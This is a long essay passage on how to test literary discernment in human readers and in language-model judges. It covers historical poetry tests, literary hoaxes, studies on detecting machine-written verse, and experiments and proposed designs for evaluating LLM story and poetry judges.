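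### Spoiled poems in the 1920s and 1930s

Researchers gave people dominance tests a century before anyone gave them to language models. For "A Measure of Ability to Judge Poetry" (1921), Allan Abbott and Marion Rex Trabue of Teachers College, Columbia University, took short passages of verse and made three spoiled versions of each. One falsified the feeling, usually by making it gushing, one made the imagery commonplace, and one damaged the metre. A group of poets, editors, critics and professors had judged the original the best of the four. Each form of the test had thirteen of these sets, and test-takers had to mark the best version in each.

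A guesser would get about three right. In 1923, 90 university seniors who planned to teach English took the test and averaged 6.9. Only three made no mistakes. Guessing produces seven or more right answers about 2% of the time, so a score of seven is decent evidence of discernment. Thirty-eight of the 90 scored lower, even though each form included a nursery rhyme and some famous poems that a student of English might have known.

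In the late 1930s the psychologist Melvin Rigg, in *Measuring the Ability to Judge Poetry*, reduced the choice to two passages, one by a recognised poet and one a deliberately inferior parody. Byron's "She walks in beauty, like the night", for example, appeared beside a jingle that began "My love is very beautiful, as beautiful as night". Each of the two forms had 40 pairs. With two options, the share of right answers gives d′ directly:

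d′ = √2 × z(share right)

| Group | Number of people | Median right, form C | Median right, form D | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school pupils | 402 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Undergraduates | 286 | 25.5 | 26.1 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Experts | 50 | 36.7 | 35.6 | 1.7 to 2.0 |

About half of the undergraduates would fail a test that required 26 right answers. If they count as competent readers, a model's failure on these pairs would be weak evidence that it lacked a competent reader's ability. It would be much stronger evidence that the model lacked the experts' ability. At most four of the 50 experts scored below the top quarter of undergraduates on either form, so a model without the experts' ability would be at least 12 times as likely to fail as one with it.

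Many of the pupils weren't guessing, even though their median score was close to chance. Their scores on the two forms, taken on separate days, correlated at 0.72, and guessing would have given a correlation near zero. A quarter of them also beat the average undergraduate, whereas only about 4% of guessers would get 26 right. For the median to stay so low, the other pupils must have included many who guessed, or some who consistently preferred the parodies. A group of readers or model judges can therefore average near chance even if it includes some who judge well and others who consistently prefer the worse text.

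The experts' scores may overstate their ability. Rigg had asked 47 professors and three poets to check that the originals were better, and a smaller panel then discussed the close cases, so the experts helped set the standard by which he measured experts. They were supposed to ignore authorship, but a professor of English could recognize Byron's line and identify the original without judging its quality.

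### Did the tests measure taste or obedience?

*A Question of Standards* (1925), an unsigned article in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, objected that anyone who had learned the standards of the day could do well on Abbott and Trabue's test, and that a student in 1850 would have chosen differently. Its example was Carl Sandburg's poem "Fog". In the original, fog arrives "on little cat feet", while in the spoiled version the speaker asks who sends the fog, and Echo credits "the same all-seeing Eye / That sends the still gray cat."

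The objection is strong in this case. A Victorian who loved pious verse and thought poetry needed a regular form could prefer the spoiled version without misunderstanding either poem. The two versions also differ in more than quality. Sandburg makes the fog move like a cat, but the other poem only says that fog and cats have the same maker. A better test of discernment would be to ask readers which poem's fog behaves like a cat, since readers in 1850 and 1925 should give the same answer.

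The objection is weaker for Byron, because the parody and the original belong to roughly the same tradition. The parody repeats "beautiful" without adding anything and ends with "a rich and lovely sight", which seems to be there for the rhyme. A reader might still like its simplicity. But a taste for an older kind of poetry would not easily explain why someone preferred the parodies of Byron, Tennyson and Shakespeare.

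Other critics complained that the passages were too short. Holmes (1957), in *The construction and evaluation of a test of the appreciation of poetry*, quotes a reviewer who wanted students to judge whole poems instead of Rigg's extracts, which averaged about four lines. Holmes also thought that well-read students might recognise some of the extracts, so that the test would partly measure memory, the same problem that arose when DeepSeek R1 read *Beloved*.

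Herbert Carroll's Prose Appreciation Test, from the 1930s, had a different weakness. In each of its twelve items, pupils ranked four paragraphs on one theme, usually from a classic, a second-rate novel, a pulp story and a deliberately bad text. Holmes observed that the bad paragraphs were bad mainly because they were ungrammatical, so a pupil could put them last by knowing grammar and nothing about prose style. Similarly, a language-model judge can reject a scrambled story without noticing its jokes.

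The evidence is mixed on whether such tests measure anything beyond ordinary comprehension. According to Holmes, Joseph Schachtman found in 1929 that pupils who understood literary passages well also tended to judge poetry well. But in the 1970s Alan Sanderson, in *Measuring students' appreciation of poetry*, had 95 pupils rate twelve poems and inferior imitations of them, and found no significant correlation between their scores and their reading ability. The scores did rise between grades eight and ten. Sanderson concluded that appreciation is a separate ability, though a study of 95 pupils could miss a modest correlation. The scores also had no significant correlation with teachers' opinions of how well their pupils appreciated poetry, so the test or the teachers may have been measuring something else.

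### Cambridge students and unsigned poems

The critic I. A. Richards let readers write whatever they liked about a poem. At Cambridge in the 1920s he handed out poems without their authors' names and collected his audience's comments a week later. Most of the commenters were undergraduates studying English. In *Practical Criticism*, Richards (1929) printed extracts from their comments on thirteen poems, including a sonnet by John Donne, "Piano" by D. H. Lawrence and verse that Richards thought poor. He included some contemporary poems to avoid the confusion that dated styles would cause.

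The students disagreed sharply, and many dismissed poems that critics now admire, but this could reflect taste. Richards was more troubled that many of them couldn't work out a poem's plain sense, meaning its content when paraphrased in ordinary prose. Disliking Donne's sonnet is a matter of taste unless the reason is something that isn't in the poem, which makes it a misreading. Many of the students therefore failed a fact test, often while giving confident reasons for their verdicts.

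Richards also blamed "stock responses", ready-made reactions that a poem sets off. Lawrence's poem about his mother's piano might please one reader because mothers are touching and annoy another because mothers are sentimental, though neither has paid attention to what Lawrence does with the subject. Richards didn't think all stock responses were bad, and a poet may rely on them. But critics suspect model judges of a similar failure, in which they reward the signs of literary feeling without checking how the words fit together.

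The comments don't give a reliable failure rate, because Richards chose the poems for teaching, decided himself which readings were mistaken, and didn't pair each poem with a spoiled version. But they show that educated readers can badly misunderstand a poem even with a week to read it, which makes a model's occasional misreading less remarkable.

### Nonsense by two good poets

In 1943 two Australian poets, James McAuley and Harold Stewart, wanted to find out whether admirers of modernist verse could tell it from nonsense. They invented Ern Malley, a mechanic who had died young, and by their own account wrote his works in an afternoon. They took words and phrases from whatever books were at hand, including a dictionary of quotations and a report on mosquito control, and avoided any coherent theme. They sent the poems to Max Harris, who edited the magazine *Angry Penguins*, with a letter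 from an invented sister of Malley's. Harris thought the poems were the work of a major poet and gave them a special issue in 1944, shortly before the hoaxers confessed.

If the poems were nonsense, Harris had made the mistake that Heilig attributes to OpenAI's models. But some critics thought the poems were good in spite of their authors' intentions. The English critic Herbert Read, who continued to defend them, suggested that the parody had freed the hoaxers' imaginations. This is plausible, because McAuley and Stewart were skilled poets, who would still choose some combinations over others even when joining phrases at speed. McAuley had even begun one of the poems, "Dürer: Innsbruck, 1495", as a serious work. It ends with the speaker calling himself "the black swan of trespass on alien waters", which makes good sense in a poem about discovering that somebody else has already had your vision.

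The hoax had no control, so we can't tell whether Harris was responding to the poems or only to their style. McAuley and Stewart could have sent him several versions with the phrases in different orders. If Harris had liked them all equally, Read's defence would have been hard to maintain. The sad story of Malley's death may also have influenced Harris's verdict. The American poet John Ashbery, who admired the poems, later put one in an exam beside a poem by Geoffrey Hill and asked his students which was the hoax. That is closer to a fair test, but it tested whether students could identify a poem's origin, and a student who got it wrong might still have understood both poems well.

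The Czech experiment in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* compared human and machine poems more carefully. The researchers cut existing poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write another stanza. They showed 126 people either the machine's stanza or the poet's own and asked who had written it. For nonsense verse, people answered correctly 51.4% of the time, which is no better than chance.

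GPT-4.5 did not always recognize what it was imitating. One of the originals, by the poet T. R. Field, is a prayer to a god of the sewers in invented Slavic-sounding words. GPT-4.5's continuation had none of the features of a prayer, and some of its strange words were ordinary Slovak. Yet readers rated human and machine nonsense almost the same for making sense, at 1.71 and 1.80 on a scale from 0 to 4. They may have missed a difference, or reasonably decided that neither kind makes much sense.

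The readers did worse than chance on modern poems, with 40.2% right. People who perceived no difference would have scored about 50%, so the readers were apparently noticing something and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. They noticed that the machine's modern stanzas rhymed more than the originals. They also found those stanzas more meaningful and more serious, and may have taken such qualities as signs of a human author. But the material came from only sixteen poems, so a few misleading stanzas could have lowered the score a good deal.

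### The same deer twice

In January 2013 it emerged that the poet Christian Ward had won an Exmoor Society prize with "The Deer at Exmoor", which followed Helen Mort's "The Deer" almost word for word. Mort's poem recalls deer that her mother swears they never saw. Ward changed the mother to a father and moved the scene to Exmoor, but kept even the deer's "pound-coin-coloured hooves". He said he had used Mort's poem as a model and carelessly submitted a draft that wasn't entirely his own work.

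The prize judges had missed extensive copying, but they were probably right about the quality of the writing. Mort's original, "The Deer", had won a competition in 2009, so two sets of judges had independently liked nearly the same poem. The second set's only mistake was not knowing the original, unless they had read it and failed to recognise it.

Missing a copy of Mort's poem would be harder to excuse in a language model that can recite the original than in a human judge. But people also miss copying when nobody has asked them to look for it, as reviewers of a machine-written research proposal did. A fair comparison would give people and models the same test with planted passages.

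### Can readers recognise machine writing?

Failing to recognise machine writing is even weaker evidence that a reader lacks discernment. The merit of a poem's words may not depend on who wrote them, and a machine could write a poem that even the most attentive reader couldn't tell from a person's. The reason a reader gives for preferring one text to another is what matters for discernment.

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet, such as Emily Dickinson or T. S. Eliot, and five by GPT-3.5 in imitation of that poet. The researchers used the first poems the model produced rather than picking the best. Readers identified the authorship correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 other people rated a selection of the poems and gave GPT-3.5's higher scores for qualities such as creativity and atmosphere.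 The experiment is still informative about readers, though language models have improved so much since GPT-3.5 that it is now mostly of historical interest as a test of machines.

The technology site eWeek quotes the researchers as saying that participants used the phrase "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *GPT Poetry*, found hardly an original thought or phrase in the machine's poems, and some outright nonsense. If the participants were calling intelligible poems meaningless, they were making the reverse of the mistake that Heilig found in models, which seemed to see merit in nonsense. But some of the complaints may have been fair, since Eliot can be obscure on purpose.

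Barbour, Gelder and Sumner (2025), in *Technologies of Literature*, argue that the experiment showed only that people who read little poetry like easy, formulaic poems. That is a fair limit on what it proves about poetry, but the result still matters here because voters and paid raters with similar habits often supply the human choices that researchers use to train and test judges. A judge that learns from readers who find Dickinson confusing and the imitation clear may acquire their blind spots along with their taste.

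Readers seem to have the same difficulty with short stories. The German news agency dpa (2026) reported on research from Cambridge University Press in which people couldn't tell whether stories were machine-made. They liked machine-written work if they believed a person had written it. Labels also influenced the people who compared versions of Queneau's anecdote, though less than they influenced the models.

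### The prize disputes of 2026

Jamir Nazir's story "The Serpent in the Grove" won the Caribbean regional award in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and *Granta* published it. Critics suspected that AI had written it, citing lines such as "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men". Katie Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, reports that the Commonwealth Foundation investigated, said it was satisfied that Nazir hadn't used AI, and then named him the overall winner.

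The line about the benches isn't obviously nonsense. Idle men can sit so still that they seem part of the bench, and a woman walking past might bring them back to life. Some readers will find that vivid and others forced. A person who understood the line and thought it bad would be expressing a taste, but one who dismissed it as meaningless because it sounded machine-written would be judging the supposed author instead of the sentence.

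In October 2026 the Canadian publisher Les Éditions du Boréal cut ties with the novelist Thélyson Orélien. On the day he won the Prix du roman Fnac, accusers had claimed that he used AI to write his prizewinning novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*. According to Dancey-Downs, he denied using it in his writing but said that he had used it for research. He also admitted plagiarism in earlier work, but the claim that he used AI to write the novel remains an allegation.

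Neither case can show how well juries or critics detect machine writing. To calculate d′, we would need to know what share of machine-written entries they catch and what share of human ones they wrongly flag. Scandals involve only entries that somebody suspected, so the record leaves out any machine-written stories that won prizes without arousing suspicion, and all the human stories that nobody doubted.

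### What expertise changes

Experts outperformed lay readers most clearly on the spoiled poems, where Rigg's professors and poets picked the original about 90% of the time. But between 8 and 17 of the 402 high-school pupils, depending on the form, beat the lowest quarter of experts. The prospective English teachers who took Abbott and Trabue's test did not master it despite years of studying literature. A qualification in English is therefore a poor substitute for testing readers.

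It is hard to score how well experts detect nonsense. An editor who knew modernist verse well accepted the Ern Malley poems, and other experts defended them even after learning how McAuley and Stewart had made them. A lay reader who had called the poems rubbish would have agreed with the hoaxers, but might have said the same of *The Waste Land*. To tell discernment from severity, an experimenter would have to show experts and lay readers both difficult poems that make sense and scrambled copies of them.

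Expertise helps a reader detect copying only if the reader knows the copied work. A specialist in contemporary British poetry would have been more likely to recognise Mort's poem than a professor of Victorian fiction, and a schoolchild who had studied it the week before might have done better than either.

In the Czech experiment, expertise made no detectable difference to how well people recognised machine verse. Neither frequent reading nor a literary background predicted right answers, and confident readers were no more accurate than hesitant ones. Only eight of the 126 participants had a professional background in poetry, but many literature students had also failed in an earlier pilot. Experts may still have different tastes from lay readers, since creative-writing graduates liked machine imitations of famous authors less than other readers did. So a judge that prefers machine prose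 may be no worse than many lay readers at matching experts' preferences, but its agreement with those readers is not evidence that it can detect the qualities experts respond to.

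## When does a failed test show that the ability is missing?

Suppose a judge gives both versions of Ruth's joke 8 out of 10. In a new conversation, the experimenter asks whether "Only in water" answers the man's question. The judge replies, correctly, that it does when he asks whether the boat leaks and doesn't when he asks what it costs. So the judge can detect the damage, and the equal scores must have another cause. It may not have checked the joke while scoring, or it may have detected the problem and not counted it against the joke.

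A failed test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model still fails with better elicitation. Elicitation means the prompt, format, examples or training used to bring out an ability the model has. A new prompt doesn't change the model, so if the model then succeeds, it already had the ability, unless the prompt revealed the answer. Success after training may mean that the model has learned something new.

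### Ask for a score, then ask about the flaw

To check for an unused ability, the experimenter first asks the judge for a score, without hinting that anything is wrong. In a separate conversation, the experimenter asks a question whose answer depends on the damaged lines. The score and the answer can combine in four ways.

| Does the spoiled version score lower? | Does the judge answer correctly about the damaged lines? | Likeliest explanation |
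|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It saw the damage and took off marks for it |
| No | Yes | It can see the damage but didn't look, or doesn't mind |
| Yes | No | The score fell for another reason, or the judge reacted to something it can't explain |
| No | No | The ability may be missing |

The experimenter has to ask for the score before asking about the joke, because a judge that has just answered a question about the joke will probably check it when scoring. The question also has to be neutral. "Is this joke broken?" invites a yes, so the experimenter should ask the same question about the originals and count the false alarms.

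When a judge gives the spoiled version a lower score but also gives a wrong answer, the result is easy to mistake for a pass. If the spoiled version is slightly shorter, a judge that favors long texts will mark it down without understanding it. The judge may also have detected that the altered wording was odd without being able to explain why, as a reader may dislike a sentence before working out what is wrong with it.

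When the judge answers correctly but doesn't lower the score, a third conversation can help explain why. The experimenter asks the judge to say what each line does and then score the passage, without telling it what to value. If the spoiled version's score now drops and the original's doesn't, the judge probably just hadn't examined the lines before scoring them. If it explains that Ruth's reply makes no sense and still gives the passage 8, it seems not to count that as a fault, and the experimenter can ask for its reasons. Telling the judge that the joke is broken would prove little, because a model that tends to agree with what it's told might lower the original's score too if told the same thing.

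### Fifteen poems at a time

Changing a test's format can greatly change the result. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) used 90 poems that earlier researchers had collected in three groups of 30. One group came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, another from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and the third from a web forum for beginners, where the collectors chose poems that had received no positive feedback. Each poem's source served as the "ground truth."

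When Claude 3 Opus read the 90 poems one at a time and guessed which of the three groups each belonged to, it got 54 right, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the real groups. The researchers then had it rank sets of 15 poems by quality, with five from each group, and averaged each poem's positions over 100 sets. The correlation rose to 0.87, which is what we would get if 74 of the poems were in the right third of the ranking and the other 16 were in an adjacent third. GPT-4o improved from 0.62 to 0.82.

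Some of the improvement may come from averaging about 17 readings of each poem. But Claude did much worse when it ranked all 90 poems in one prompt, with a correlation for quality of only 0.57 even after ten such rankings were averaged. Judging the poems in small sets therefore seems to have helped more than repetition.

Ranking also prevents a judge from rating every poem highly. An April 2024 version of GPT-4, reading poems one at a time, put only one of the 90 in the bottom group. It put 34 poems in the right group, hardly better than the 30 expected from guessing, yet its correlation was 0.57, the same as Claude's. It ordered the poems about as well as Claude but was far more lenient, so its accuracy alone would have made it seem barely able to tell them apart.

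The higher correlation shows that Claude could already sort these poems by origin better than its first result suggested, but not that it perceived what makes a poem good. Most of the separation was between the beginners' poems, whose rankings for quality averaged 3.3 points out of 15, and the two groups from magazines, which averaged 9.1 and 11.7. Clumsy rhymes or spelling mistakes might be enough to pick out many beginners' poems. The prompt also asked Claude to list the authors, so it apparently saw their names and may have recognised some of those published in *Poetry*. Where a poem appeared is also a questionable measure of merit. In the earlier research, ordinary readers' ratings of quality correlated at −0.33 with the same groups, which could reflect a difference in taste.

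Another result is a better reason to doubt Claude's reading. Sawicki and colleagues also had Claude rank the poems by how unlike other poems they were and, separately, by how similar they were. The second ranking should have been roughly the reverse of the first, but the poems from *Poetry* averaged highest on both, with 10.8 points for being unlike other poems and 11.2 for being similar. The beginners' poems came last on both. Claude seems to have ranked the poems by a general impression of quality both times.

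Comparison doesn't help every judge. In 2026 *POLARIS* tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other judges on stories by models ranging from weak to excellent. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared two stories whose scores on its own rubric differed by 15 to 30 points, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 31% of the time. It can't have considered those stories equal, so whatever its taste, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong for each of the other pairs, which makes at least a third of all the verdicts wrong. It also scored Claude Opus 4.6's stories higher than GPT-5.4-mini's, by 83.0 to 74.9, but preferred Opus's in only 9% of pairwise comparisons. A researcher who tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only on pairs would have badly underestimated it. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, gave the same verdict in both orders 64% of the time when its own scores differed by 15 to 30 points, and 99% of the time when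 they differed by more than 60.

### Prompts that change severity or taste

A prompt can bring a judge's scores closer to people's without making the judge a better reader. In *Poller*, Wang, Wong and colleagues (2026) collected 40 unpublished poems from five Chinese poets and had GPT-4-Turbo write a reading of each, covering eight points such as imagery and rhythm. The poets scored these readings out of 100, and then model judges scored them too, so the judges were assessing interpretations of the poems rather than the poems themselves.

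With a plain prompt, GPT-4-Turbo gave the readings an average of 93.5, while the poets gave them 79.1. The researchers then told the model to act as the poet and had it state that role before marking. They also gave it a biography, the poet's views on poetry and critics' comments. Its average fell to 84.9, and its average error over the eight points fell from 14.4 to 6.1.

The error here is the distance between the judge's average mark and the poets' average mark on each point, so a program that gave every reading 79 without looking at it would have an error of only 1.1, lower than any judge's in the experiment. The persona made GPT-4-Turbo less generous, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether it also ranked the readings more as the poets did, which they would need to show that it had become more discerning. Without the instruction for the judge to state its role first, the persona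 cut GPT-4-Turbo's error only to 10.5 and raised Qwen2.5-Turbo's from 8.6 to 13.6.

Other prompts tell a judge what to like. *Frankentext* (2025) asks Claude to prefer striking expression, even if it is rough, and to penalise ornamental or overly literary prose. A judge with these instructions might well give Heilig's sentence about the eschaton a low mark, but possibly only because the sentence is ornate. It might give an equally low mark to the line about the rain that silvers the kerb and the kerb that silvers the man.

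The rubric in *POLARIS* comes closer to testing whether a judge can tell sense from nonsense. Models trained to earn the rubric's rewards wrote purple prose, so *POLARIS* added a penalty of up to 20 points for overwrought language. The penalty covers sentences that are grammatical but meaningless, such as "his thoughts moved like the silence of forgotten umbrellas", but it also covers passages where every metaphor works and there are simply too many of them. A judge could take 12 points off a passage of either kind, and the total wouldn't show whether it had noticed the difference. To measure discernment, the rubric would need separate items for excess and for nonsense.

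The researchers used this rubric to train a small model, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Another judge, GPT-5.4, then scored the stories on a different rubric, taken from EQ-Bench. Their purple prose score fell only from 15.5 to 14.5 out of 20, where higher is worse, while their overall quality score rose from 42.6 to 59.8 out of 100. Two human readers also found the trained model's prose overloaded, and one complained that its metaphors often didn't match the action. So the penalty did little to reduce purple prose. This doesn't show that the judges were unable to detect it, since GPT-5.4 reported plenty of it when scoring with a rubric that included it.

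Sometimes a judge notices that stories are incoherent, but the formula that combines its scores still ranks them too high. *POLARIS* includes a model trained only to imitate human stories, which wrote long, broken ones. GPT-5.4 gave them 2.7 out of 20 for coherence, and noted correctly that they contained hardly any forced metaphors. EQ-Bench's usual formula for long stories counts the forced-metaphor item five times, so the broken stories got an overall score of 41.9, while stories by the same model before that training got 32.2. When the researchers counted all the items equally, the broken stories got 26.0 and the earlier ones 42.6.

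### What training can add

A judge that fails with every prompt may still improve with training, as LitBench's judges did. In *StoryAlign*'s benchmark, StoryRMB, the judge reads a prompt and four stories and must pick the story people prefer. Random guessing would score 25%. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. The researchers then trained two small models on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Qwen3-8B improved from 53.5% to 75.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 24.3% to 61.4%.

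Llama's first score is what we would expect from a model that couldn't tell the stories apart. It could also come from a model that had some preferences but couldn't express them in the required format. Training might have taught Llama to read stories better, or only to report what it already noticed. An experimenter could get some evidence of which happened by training Llama on just a hundred pairs. If that produced most of the improvement, including on kinds of fault missing from the hundred pairs, Llama probably had much of the ability already.

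StoryRMB measures agreement, partly with other language models. Four models scored the candidate stories, and people checked the result, ranking the stories themselves only when the models disagreed strongly. In the training data, about 46,000 of the pairs are based on people's writing or reading habits, and a language model chose the better story in most of the rest. A judge trained on a language model's choices could learn that model's tastes.

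The same researchers ran another test that relies less on models. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked them. The researchers then compared their best judge's choice of story with that of each of five older reward models. People had ranked the best judge's choice higher in 68% to 75% of cases and lower in 14% to 26%. One model wrote all 16 stories, so a general preference for human or machine prose can't explain the result. This is good evidence that training brought the judge closer to those readers' rankings.

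A test based on readers' preferences still isn't a test of discernment, because readers may have had many reasons for preferring one story. The training data included human stories paired with worse rewrites, which might teach a judge to notice a bad ending, or just to recognise a machine's rewrite. The researchers had a similar problem in early experiments, when a judge trained directly on human stories against machine ones learned quickly but performed poorly. They attributed this to the large gap in quality and to superficial differences. To find out what the final judge learned, they could ask people to make small, damaging changes to new stories, then test the judge on them before and after training. If it improved on these too, the case for better discernment would be much stronger.

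### Passing without understanding

A judge can also pass a test without having the ability that the test is meant to measure. As with a failure, the strength of the evidence is a ratio:

P(pass | reads well) / P(pass | uses a shortcut)

Suppose 95% of judges that read well pass a cliché test, but so do 90% of programs that look up phrases in a list. The ratio of the two pass rates is only about 1.06, so a pass is only slight evidence that a judge reads well rather than matching phrases. NC Bench (2026) gave a horror story by GPT-5 full marks for cliché density and for avoiding character names typical of AI, and 77.1% for the frequency of words typical of AI. A program can calculate measures like these without following the story. For example, it could find every use of "her heart skipped a beat" without identifying the character.

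The test may also have been in the judge's training data. Heilig suspects that OpenAI taught its models to recognise his test phrases. If so, a model could give his published nonsense a low score and still give a high score to a new sentence of the same kind. This could also happen without deliberate training, because news reports such as the one in The Star print the phrases, and models learn from text on the web.

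To check whether a judge is familiar with the published items, an experimenter can write new ones by the same method and compare the results. If the judge rejects 95% of the published nonsense but only 60% of the new nonsense, familiarity probably accounts for much of the difference. The experimenter should also keep some items private for testing later models.

If a judge keeps failing a sound test even with good prompts, it lacks some discernment or isn't using it. Passing shows only that the judge avoided one mistake, and it may still make others.

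### A small combined test

A useful test of all four warning signs could be fairly small. The example below uses 120 passages of about 300 words each. The passages are unpublished, so the judge can't know them, and each is by a different writer, so one writer's habits can't dominate the results.

| Sign | What the judge compares | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled text | 40 passages and copies in which a few changed words ruin a joke, motive or image | The original is better |
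| Ornate nonsense | 40 ornate passages and copies with the nouns rearranged | The version that makes sense is better |
| Cliché and copying | 40 passages in two versions, one with a new phrase and one with a stock or copied phrase | The judge identifies the stock or copied phrase |
| Changed presentation | All 120 pairs again, in the other order and with reworded instructions | The same as before |

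For copying, the experimenter uses only sentences that the judge has already recited in a separate conversation.

Before the test, five experienced readers with different tastes compare each original with its spoiled or nonsensical copy, without knowing which is which. The experimenter keeps a pair only if all five prefer the original. If the readers were guessing, they would all choose the original in one pair out of 32, so few worthless pairs would survive. But suppose one good reader in five would prefer the altered version. All five would still choose the original about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and with ten readers the figure would be 11%. A larger panel is therefore worth the money. The readers should also give their reasons, because a pair is no use if they preferred the original for a reason other than the planted damage. *Death of the Novel(ty)* offers a good model, since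 it had writers judge separately whether an expression made sense on its own and whether it made sense in context.

A different group of readers then takes the test to provide the human baseline. The panel chose the right answers, so its own scores would be too high.

The judge gets several prompts. One asks which passage is better, another has the judge paraphrase both passages before choosing, and a third gives a few worked examples from other texts. These prompts may help the judge read closely, but they don't mention the damage. The experimenter picks the best prompt using 20 extra pairs before running the real test. If the experimenter instead tried four prompts on the same 40 pairs and kept the best result, a judge that was only guessing would have about a 15% chance of passing, assuming the attempts were independent.

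Here are invented results for the spoiled texts, with the judge's choices averaged over both orders. The yes-or-no questions about damaged lines are split equally between originals and copies, so guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | Human readers | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the original, simple prompt | 88% | 52% | 56% | 15% |
| Prefers the original, best prompt | – | 54% | 86% | 17% |
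| Same choice in both orders, simple prompt | – | 35% | 50% | 94% |
| Right about the damaged lines | 93% | 53% | 91% | 92% |
| Right about simple facts elsewhere in the passage | 99% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

Judge A's results support the conclusion that it lacks the ability. It can follow instructions and answer easy questions, but it can't tell whether a reply answers a question, and no prompt tried so far has helped. Human readers find the same pairs easy. The conclusion applies only to this model and this kind of damage, and someone may still find a prompt that works.

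Judge B was badly prompted. It could already answer the questions, and it chose nearly as well as the human readers when it had to paraphrase the passages first. A developer who keeps using the simple prompt will still get bad verdicts from it.

Judge C notices the damage and consistently prefers the damaged text, which is evidence that it has a different taste. But it may have misunderstood the question, like the judge that took "creative" to mean "unusual", so the experimenter should reword the question and ask for reasons. A real taste should also predict C's choices on new passages. Even then, the taste would be strange, since every reader on the panel rejected it, and C might be useless for grading stories, but it would still be able to see what is on the page.

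A milder version of C would detect the damage but rate most pairs equal. If the prompt required it to pick a winner, it would score close to 50% and could be mistaken for A or B. Allowing ties would reveal the difference, because this judge would declare a tie in both orders and could explain what had changed.

Real judges will probably show some of the four signs and not others. One might notice every broken joke but be fooled by ornate nonsense, so the experimenter should report the four signs separately. A judge that scored 95% on three of them and 50% on nonsense would average 84%, which looks respectable even though the judge can't tell when ornate prose has stopped making sense.
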